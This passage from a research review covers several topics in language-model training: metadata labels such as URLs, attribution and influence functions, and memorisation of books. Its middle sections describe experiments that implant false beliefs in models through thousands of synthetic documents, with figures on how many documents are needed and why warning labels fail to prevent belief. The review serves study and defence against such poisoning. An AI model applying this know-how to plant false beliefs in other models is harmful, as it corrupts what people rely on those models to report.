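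The result with topic labels is better evidence for grouping, because a page's topic is a poor guide to its accuracy. Another test also supports grouping. When the researchers kept only the most common 2 per cent of addresses and marked the rest "unknown", the model did worse than with all of them, even though the addresses they kept covered 65 per cent of the documents. So addresses with about 100 pages or fewer must have contributed to the gain, and a model has little opportunity to learn how accurate such a small site is.

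Gao and colleagues leave two hypotheses open. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or it may organise what it learns by source without distinguishing good sources from bad ones.

### Which labels help?

Two papers from the same group in Lausanne seem to disagree about which labels speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) found that only web addresses sped up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) found that labels for quality and topic could help too. In both papers, models with 1.5 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu.

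The May paper used full addresses, which include the part after the domain name. The label came before the text in nine out of ten cases and was empty in the rest. A model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels had no such effect, and adding either to the address cancelled the gain.

The quality scores in the May paper were whole numbers, and FineWeb-Edu includes only pages that score at least 3 out of 5, so the label had just three possible values. The topic and format labels came from fixed lists of 24 each. In November, the researchers added a two-digit quality score and a more detailed description of topic and format in a language model's own words. The results for the old, coarse labels are identical in the two papers on every test, so they probably come from the same runs, and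 the later paper doesn't contradict the earlier one.

The table shows the average score on nine tests in *Beyond URLs*, in per cent. Without labels, the score was 46.7.

| Label | Possible values | Label before the text | Label after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | About one per page | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Detailed quality score | 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
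| Topic and format from fixed lists | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | Unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| The same five new tokens on every document | 1 | 47.1 | – |

The researchers conclude that a label before the text has to be fine-grained to help. This holds within each type of label but not between types, since 26 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not. The five tokens in the last row were the same for every document, so they carried no information about its source, yet they helped nearly as much as the detailed quality scores. The researchers found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, and suggest that it had learned to infer quality for itself.

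All these differences are small. The researchers averaged three runs only for labels that beat standard training, so they could have missed a useful label that did poorly in one run by chance.

When the label comes after the text instead, the model has to predict it from the document, and here the researchers include this prediction in the loss. They suggest that this encourages the model to form a better summary of the text. With the best of these labels, a model matched the standard one after 80 billion tokens. Coarse quality scores helped more than detailed ones when placed after the text, perhaps because too much of the training went into predicting the second digit.

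A full address can also contain part of the text. The address of a Wikipedia article, for example, includes its title, so the model can copy words from it. The researchers think this is why addresses lowered the training loss faster than other labels did. The domain name alone gave an average of 47.2 per cent and the rest of the address alone gave 46.9, both lower than the full address. So the site's identity and the page's topic both contribute to the benefit.

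The May paper did not reproduce MeCo's gain. Its MeCo run scored 46.7 per cent, the same as standard training. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain this. Some developers have adopted labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, describes placing a document's type, language, domain and source before its text in pretraining.

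### Why labels can make short prompts harder

The May paper also found that addresses helped more when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples before each question, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8 per cent, against 46.7 for the standard model. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) had seen a much stronger version of this in an artificial language, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* A program starts with one symbol and replaces it with two or three others according to a rule. It then does the same to each new symbol, for five rounds in total. Each round has two possible sets of rules, so there are 2⁵ = 32 grammars. A label can show the model which set the program used in some or all of the rounds.

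Half of the training sequences had labels. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabeled sequence and checked whether the completion was grammatical. The table shows the percentage of correct completions.

| Rounds labelled in training | 5 symbols in the prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| 1 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| 3 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
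| 5 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

With five symbols, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely, but with 25 or more they did about as well as the model without labels or slightly better. The researchers also used linear classifiers to try to read the grammar from the models' activations. This worked much worse for models trained with three or five labels when the prompt was short, but most of the difference disappeared after a long prompt.

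Their explanation is that the model has to infer a hidden property of the text, here the grammar, before it can continue it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) applies the same idea to a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the probability of the next token is

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

where the sum covers both sources. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the right answer to a question has a probability of 0.9 in Wikipedia text and 0.3 in Reddit text. A model that is 90 per cent sure it is reading Wikipedia gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If it can't tell the two apart, the probability falls to 0.60.

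Labelling training text with its source makes it easier for the model to learn how text from each source continues, but gives the model less practice at recognising the source without a label. Only a long prompt contains enough clues about the source to make up for this. This would also explain why addresses helped in the May paper only when the prompt included worked examples.

The explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that the models' loss on unlabelled text was almost the same whether or not they were trained with labels. This was true even around the fifth symbol, where the rate of correct completions differed by up to 81 percentage points. Higuchi and colleagues say that training with labels makes models better at predicting text within each grammar but worse at recognizing the grammar, and that these effects balance. For that to be the whole reason, the two effects would have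 to cancel out almost exactly at every position measured.

Web text is also much less strict than these grammars. In the grammars, one wrong symbol makes a whole sequence incorrect, but a model that mistakes a news article for a blog can still write a sensible next sentence. The collapse at five symbols is therefore a warning that labels can do harm, but nothing like it has appeared in the tests of real addresses on web text.

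### Faster learning and trust in a source

We would expect faster learning if models gave more of their capacity to facts from reliable sites. But the label may help just by keeping different kinds of text apart, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's token. In that case, a model could learn a joke about Apple's chief executive and a biography of him equally well.

The test averages can't distinguish these possibilities because they aren't broken down by the site each fact came from. A model would score higher if it had learned more from every site, or if it had learned more from encyclopaedias and less from forums.

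Labels can also help a model choose between facts it has already learned. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. They trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then named the relevant country in the prompt for both kinds of model and checked whether each model's preferences shifted towards the right answer for each of two countries.

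The 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels did this for 24.1 per cent of question pairs, compared with 21.4 per cent for the model trained without them. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 per cent. Naming the country in the prompt therefore accounts for most of the effect, and training with labels adds a little. Each model was trained only once.

Both answers to these questions are correct somewhere, so a preference for one country's answer is not evidence about reliability. But the result shows that a source label can affect which fact a model uses, as well as which facts it stores. An experiment on trust would have to separate these two effects.

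An experimenter could test this by inserting invented facts into ordinary web text, with a random half under an encyclopaedia's address and the rest under a forum's. Both halves would have the same style and number of exposures. After a final training stage without addresses, the experimenter would ask about the facts without naming either site. If the model answered correctly about more of the encyclopaedia's facts, the address must have affected what it learned or how easily it could recall it. If scrambled addresses gave the same result, the model must have learned each site's standing from its pages rather than its name.

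### Training a model to name its sources

A model that learns from labelled text can't necessarily identify the source of a fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama to do this. They continued its training on 100,000 synthetic documents, each with an identifier and a few facts about two or more invented people. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the right document, using half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

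The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it was at the start or end of each document, the model was bad at citing documents from the second half. To cite a document, the model must go from a single fact to the identifier. An identifier at the start trains it only in the opposite direction, which is the problem behind the reversal curse. An identifier at the end trains it to predict the identifier, but always after the whole document. MeCo puts the address first and leaves it out of the loss, so it probably doesn't teach a model to name the site a fact came from.

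Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, its first citation was the right document 47.3 per cent of the time, though the researchers restricted it to real identifiers. The method made the training text about 80 per cent longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With the identifier only at the end, the model could still learn to cite, but it needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders, and it had to write out the rest of the document before naming it. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

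Apart from these reordered copies, each fact appeared in only one document, so the model never had to choose between two sources. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses a more realistic test, in which a model must cite Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers by title.

Khalifa and colleagues also measured how many facts the model could recall, which the tests of web addresses did not. The model answered 80.9 per cent of questions correctly without identifiers and 88.8 per cent when they appeared after every sentence. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, it answered 95.9 per cent correctly. The random numbers contained no information about quality, and no document was more reliable than any other, so the identifiers must have helped for some reason other than trust. Real web addresses could help for the same reason, although they appear once per page and many pages share them.

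## Does marking a source as false or unreliable stop a model from absorbing it?

A web address shows a model where a text comes from, but not whether the text is true. Some texts indicate much more plainly that a claim is false. A fact-checking article repeats a rumour in order to deny it, and a satirical site may carry a notice that its stories are made up. A human reader who sees the notice discounts the story, but a model in training still has to predict the story's words, and each prediction changes its parameters.

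### Which falsehoods take hold

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough tests, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents to implant 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they started with a background story of several paragraphs in which the claim was true, with supporting research and consequences. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that fitted the story. The training text was therefore much richer than a false sentence repeated thousands of times.

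| Kind of claim | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The model treated it as true, and its activations did not give it away |
| Recent event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The model treated it as true, and its activations gave away two of five such claims |
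| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The model treated it as true in most tests, but its activations gave it away |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used it in some tasks but often dropped it under scrutiny |

The results for the latest events look better than they are because the researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The false version was often that no such event had happened, and even the unmodified model tended to treat that version as more plausible.

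Slocum and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which claims a model would absorb. The unmodified model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, did not predict this well. The probability it gave the false answer in multiple-choice questions was a much better predictor, accounting for close to 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. A model's main protection against a falsehood here is its earlier knowledge, so it has little protection on subjects where that knowledge is limited.

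More reasoning didn't help either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and prompted it to check its knowledge for contradictions while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer, it gave 350 °F as the common advice for cakes but still chose 450 °F. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models treated the implanted claims as true at least as often as smaller ones.

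A model might still repeat a claim without representing it as true, so the researchers trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. But they did the same when the claim was only in the prompt, and prompted models often abandoned their claims when challenged, so this test is too easy to pass. A stricter version used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. Probes trained on the other statements identified most of the false claims, missing only the more plausible events in the table. This difference in activations may not reflect disbelief, because one probe responded partly to how ordinary a statement sounded, and the invented documents contained far more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do.

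### How much false text it takes

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Models usually absorbed the claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. Adding more documents mostly helped with blatantly false claims and harder tests.

Training on fewer documents, repeated more often to keep the total amount of training the same, made little difference for the plausible claims. For one blatantly false claim, the share of answers that fitted it fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the model trained on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000.

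These figures don't show how many false web pages it would take to mislead a model, even though a few million tokens is very little compared with a pretraining collection. The false documents made up about half of the fine-tuning text, and probably few of the ordinary web pages in the other half covered the same subject. The false documents also came after all of pretraining, and Wei and colleagues found that models retain more from text seen late in training than from text spread over the whole run. The same documents scattered through pretraining, among many accurate pages about baking, might have a much smaller effect.

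The content of the documents also mattered. The first versions contradicted the background story, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Revising them to agree with the story and state the claim directly made the model treat the claim as true much more often. Making them look more realistic helped much less. This fits the earlier finding that training doesn't filter out coherent errors.

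A varied set of documents also led the model to apply a claim more widely. When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the background story, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with a varied set, but it was much less likely to use the claim in tasks that depended on it only indirectly.

### Warnings at the top of every document

Slocum and colleagues tested warnings by putting a sentence at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer warning also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both warnings reduced how often the model treated blatant errors as true, but they had little or no effect on the more plausible claims.

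The researchers then tried more obvious warnings, such as "a fake document from Makebelievistan". Again, these made models less likely to absorb the blatant errors but not the other false claims. The same happened when they trained models on invented conversations instead of documents and put the warning at the start of the user's question or the assistant's reply.

When the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it found the warning and identified the text as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly artificial, yet training on them still changed its answers. After training, the model rated documents about some of the plausible claims as more realistic than real web pages.

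A model also absorbed a false claim just as firmly when it had general knowledge of the method. Before implanting the claim, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that describes how to implant false claims this way.

One reason may lie in the training step itself. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of p, the loss changes with the model's raw score for that token, z, at a rate of

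∂L/∂z = −(1 − p)

so the push towards the token is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the model reads "bake the cake at" and gives "450" a probability of 0.02. The push is 0.98. If a warning that the document is false makes the model expect an odd temperature, the probability might rise to 0.10, but the push is still 0.90. The warning would have to make the false claim almost certain before it removed most of the push.

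Little in the training text would penalise the model for giving 450 °F where there is no warning, though it could in principle confine that answer to documents with a warning and keep giving 350 °F elsewhere. The test questions carry no warning, and by then the model has learned the claim from thousands of documents.

Slocum and colleagues did find one change that stopped the model from believing the claims. They trained it on conversations whose system prompt (the standing instructions given before a user's first message) stated the false claims, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer treated even the plausible claims as true. They suggest that the training changed a role the model was playing, not its normal way of answering. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief in the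 claims but did not prevent it in every case.

A simpler explanation follows from the formula. A chat model whose system prompt contains the claims and tells it to go along with them would already give the false answers a high probability, perhaps 0.95, which leaves a push of only 0.05 and so very little to learn. The longer warning is evidence against this, because it also summarised the false story and so must have made the claims easier to predict, yet it hardly reduced how much the model absorbed. But a chat model may follow a system prompt much more closely than a preamble to a document. Repeating the training with a system prompt that states the claims as plain facts and doesn't mention pretending could settle the question. If the model still didn't absorb the claims, predictability would be enough to explain the result.

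A fixed label can make a model less likely to bring up a claim in unrelated conversations without much changing how often it treats the claim as true. The researchers' standard method put the same meaningless tag before every invented document but did not train the model to predict the tag. Models trained without the tag tended to bring up their new claim in conversations on other subjects. Training with the tag made this much less common, but the model still treated the claim as true about as often when the subject came up. So the model had linked mentioning the claim to the tag, but could still use the claim when the tag was absent.

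All the warnings came at the start of the text. Khalifa and colleagues found that models linked facts to a document's identifier much better when the identifier followed every sentence, so repeating a warning beside each false statement might work better than a single notice. A text could also deny the claim in the same sentence that states it, as fact-checkers do. Unlike a notice at the top, this would change the words the model has to predict.

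### Famous institutions and invented ones

Slocum and colleagues separately tested the effect of a source's apparent credibility, with the implicit meta-learning results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues in mind. They rewrote the false documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The choice of source made no difference to how firmly the model absorbed the claims.

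Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened some results, especially on a test where the model is shown the true and false stories side by side and must choose the more likely one. But those stories are highly technical, so documents in everyday language prepared the model less well for the test. The rewriting also made many documents more generic.

This seems to conflict with the preference for newspapers over novels that Li and colleagues measured. In their main test, though, even a slight preference could decide between two rival versions of a fact. Here the model trained on only one version, in tens of thousands of documents, and many scores were close to the maximum. A comparison at around 5,000 documents, when the model is just starting to learn the claims, would be more likely to detect an effect of credibility. Also, none of the rewritten versions attributed the claims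 to a disreputable source, so the result doesn't show how a model would learn from a well-known hoax site.

### Dubious sources in the prompt

A model can more easily discount a document in its prompt, because the prompt contains both the claim and its source. *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured how well models do this. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to the forum 4chan, fan fiction and rambling, anonymous conspiracy texts. Each document came with a web address or other label for its source. In one example, an encyclopaedia article gives an agency's annual budget as 11 billion dollars, while a character in a story recalls reading that it was 9.5 billion.

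The test has three tasks. In the first, only a dubious document contains the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a good source and a dubious one give different answers, and the model should choose the good source's. In the third, the model should write a factual summary that leaves out anything found only in the dubious document. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources, along with irrelevant web pages as distraction. The table gives error rates in per cent when the dubious document was an unattributed text and the good source, if there was one, was *Britannica*.

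| Model | Only the dubious text has the answer | The two sources disagree | Summary of both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 99.7 | 2.7 | 26.8 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 42.2 |

Most models almost always repeated the dubious claim when nothing else in the prompt answered the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, but its error rate rose to 71.3 per cent when the claim came from fan fiction. All the models made far fewer errors when a more reliable source contradicted the claim, so they must have had some ability to identify the more reliable one.

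Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 in the table) do much better on all three tasks. The figures clearly support this only when the sources disagree. With a single dubious source, o3 and o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o, and o3 used the dubious text in summaries about twice as often as GPT-4o did. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones in the same family. Llama 3 70B, for example, was arguably worse than the 8-billion-parameter version at resolving contradictions.

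A model can identify a bad source and still use it. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs confirmation from other sources, but its summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that models commonly flag the problem early in their reasoning, then gradually lose track of the warning.

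The error rates also include some merely cautious answers. In a version with real news articles, the researchers paired reports from Reuters with reports from unreliable sites and inserted a conflicting detail into each, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Any answer other than the Reuters version counted as an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24 per cent, but it answered "I don't know" in 22 per cent of all cases, so it seldom accepted the unreliable report. When it was asked to explain, its response usually named Reuters as the more trustworthy source, even though it had not given the Reuters version as its answer.

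These rates are for models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since replaced. The use of invented subjects is also a limitation, because some models suspected that the material was fictional.

Wording that casts doubt on a claim in the prompt can make models somewhat less likely to accept it. Du and colleagues found that models were less likely than average to accept that London is the capital of France when the prompt presented the claim as someone else's belief, as in "My brother believes the capital of France is London". Models further trained to follow instructions were also less likely to accept false claims than versions without that training. But those models had already learned the right answer, whereas the models in the SMeL Test had no prior knowledge of the subject, and those of Slocum and colleagues had none of events after their training data ended.

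Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that models handle sources poorly because pretraining documents usually carry no record of where they came from and are seldom grouped by subject. They suggest that including web addresses in pretraining might help. The modest gains from MeCo don't show whether it would.

### Why a learned tag can do more than a plain warning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags partly reduced what a model internalised, but Slocum and colleagues' plain-English warnings had almost no effect on whether models internalised plausible claims. The difference is probably due to the models' other training data.

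In stage 1 of the tag experiment, the training answers contradicted many of the definitions that carried the unreliable tag, which gave the model a reason to treat the tag as a sign of error. Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time. Their warning appeared on thousands of documents, but these all supported that claim, and the fine-tuning text included no other claims from which the model could learn that text with this warning is wrong.

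The model had presumably seen warnings about false text in pretraining, and it could interpret them correctly when asked. But nothing in ordinary training requires a model with that ability to also learn less from the text that follows a warning.

Sutradhar and Roger provide some evidence that a model needs to train on many tagged claims before the tag has a general effect on new ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim inside a tag in the prompt. They then put new claims inside the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it did so 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. These new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on claims from two public data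 sets.

They also put the same tag on documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood. This precaution makes sense only if a model could learn this from a tag that always appears with false claims. However, the tag was present when the model answered, so the experiment shows how a tag can change how a model uses a claim in its prompt. It doesn't measure how much a model learns from a tagged document.

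Combining the two methods could test the explanation. One model would train on a thousand false claims in documents with a warning, along with questions and answers that contradict the claims. It would also train on true claims in documents without a warning, along with questions and answers that agree with them. A second model would get the same documents and answers, but with the warnings distributed at random. Both would then train on new, plausible false claims in documents with the warning, with nothing else to contradict them. If the first model treated fewer of these new claims as true than the second did, a warning could protect a model after all, provided the model had learned from earlier training that the warning usually marks an error.

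## Which real training documents do models draw on when they answer?

Khalifa and colleagues added identifiers to training documents so that a model could learn to cite them. Most models train on text without such identifiers, so researchers have to work out afterwards which documents a model drew on for an answer. They can look for documents that state the answer, share its wording, or made it more likely by changing the model's parameters. These searches often find different documents.

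### Training again without a document

The most direct test is to remove a document from the training data, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. Retraining separately for each of several billion documents is too expensive, so researchers who retrain usually remove many texts at once.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 passages that OLMo 2 1B could continue word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model. The new model could still complete a significant share of the passages. Many of the memorised texts were licences and other boilerplate, so slightly different copies had probably stayed in the data. Removing one document shows little about its importance if others contain nearly the same text.

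Models can also recall facts whose obvious sources are missing from the training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which removing or anonymising mentions of people and places suppressed learning of facts about them. But it also cites a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues, in which models recalled some facts even though no training passage seemed to mention both halves of the fact. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to guesses at common answers and to knowledge of related facts.

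### Estimating the effect from gradients

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It extends the dot product of two gradients, which approximates how far a training step on one text lowers the loss on another. For a training document z and a question with its answer, z′, the influence is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document and ∇L(z′) is the gradient of the loss on the answer, both at the end of training. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely.

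As a made-up example, suppose a model has two parameters and both gradients are 1 for each. The plain dot product is 1 + 1 = 2, and the two parameters contribute equally. If the loss has a curvature of 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for the other, the influence is 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, and nearly all of it comes from the low-curvature parameter. The high-curvature parameter would hardly move if the document were missing, because the rest of the training text largely determines its value.

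For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use a much simpler approximation. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the standard mathematical fixes for this problem change what the score estimates. They add that the leave-one-out effect itself varies with the randomness of training and can miss the combined effect of a group of documents. If 200 pages give the height of Everest, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the height from those pages.

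Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores against retraining. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, the sentences must have taught it and should get high influence scores. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. How many were relevant, and in what way, depended on the subject, model size and approximation method.

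### The documents behind facts and behind reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step sums, the slope of a line or simple equations.

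The answer appeared in the smaller model's 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains why its factual figure was lower.

The pool contained answers to individual steps of the reasoning questions, but the documents with those answers usually ranked below documents that demonstrated a method. One set of worked exercises on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the smaller model's 20 arithmetic questions. For questions about slopes, the top 100 documents often included computer code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, but most pairs of factual questions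 showed no such correlation. Factual answers therefore seem to depend more on particular documents than reasoning answers do.

Those documents were often ordinary. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the most influential document was a list of trivia questions and answers. When the larger model correctly answered that a housefly larva is called a maggot, the sixth most influential document was a pest-control company's web page.

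Ruis and colleagues found some evidence that removing high-scoring documents hurts a model more than removing random ones. They fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a small collection of Wikipedia text, removed 300 passages and fine-tuned it again. Perplexity was 22.15 when they chose the passages at random, 22.45 when they used the plain dot product of gradients, and 23.05 when they used influence functions. This supports the Hessian correction, but fine-tuning a small model is a much easier case than pretraining one with 35 billion parameters. The pool was also only a sample of the training data, so it may have lacked the most important documents for some answers.

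### Stating a fact and changing the answer

A document can state a fact and still have little influence on the model's answer. Ruis and colleagues found 73 documents that answered one of the smaller model's factual questions, but only 35 of them ranked in the top 1,000 for that question.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that followed invented facts through OLMo's training, examined this gap on a larger scale in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text and scored every passage for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Their method, TrackStar, is a form of influence function that ignores the size of each gradient, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest.

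The researchers compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model's gradients. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and Gecko ranks them by how close their meaning is to the query's. To measure a passage's effect, the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on it and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The last column gives the average change for the top ten passages, in percentage points.

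| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |

TrackStar was worse at finding passages that stated the fact but better at finding passages that changed the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

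Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved matched only part of the fact. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a California professor named Alemayehu. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, perhaps because it associated the name with Ethiopia. For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top result was a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. Other results were irrelevant. For the city where Cadillac began, TrackStar returned a podcast about comics.

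The measure in the last column gives TrackStar an advantage, because the effect of one small training step is close to what TrackStar calculates. The measure also starts from a finished model, which may have little left to learn from a passage that taught it a fact early in training. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next. So the small gains from passages that state a fact don't mean that the model learned the fact elsewhere.

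The gap narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, and TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. Current models are much larger, so the documents that influence an answer may be more likely to state it.

TrackStar also gives some idea of where wrong answers come from. Of 1,592 answers marked wrong, 28.5 per cent had a supporting passage among TrackStar's top ten, and many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as describing Ricky Gervais as an actor instead of a comedian. Most of the influential passages were only partial matches. In this model, at least, errors seem to have come more often from guesses based on related text than from documents that stated them.

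### Searching for the same words

Exact text matching takes much less computation than an influence function and works on far larger collections. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an OLMo model's answer with all of the model's training data, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds for an answer of average length.

The system uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted in dictionary order by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match for a piece of an answer, it looks up where that piece would fall in the index and checks the entries on either side. It then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by similarity to the whole conversation. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair,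 and the system found web pages with the same words. A reader can open the original pages and judge how reliable they are.

However, Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the answer, or even support it. The model might have learned the fact from a page with different wording. Small changes can also hide the true source. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into short fragments shared by many files, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the original file first.

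### Which books can models recite?

Word-for-word recall of a long, unusual passage is stronger evidence that a model has stored the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book.

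They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In a novel published after the Llama models were trained, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

The table shows what share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, lies in passages extractable from three models trained on Books3. It uses a stricter threshold of 1 per cent.

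| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*, but it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* and 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* were extractable. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter*, although the researchers had to add the chapter headings.

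Copies elsewhere in the training data are a good explanation for some of the book passages that models memorize. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both parts contain quotations that Cooper and colleagues found in many places online. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce only a few widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

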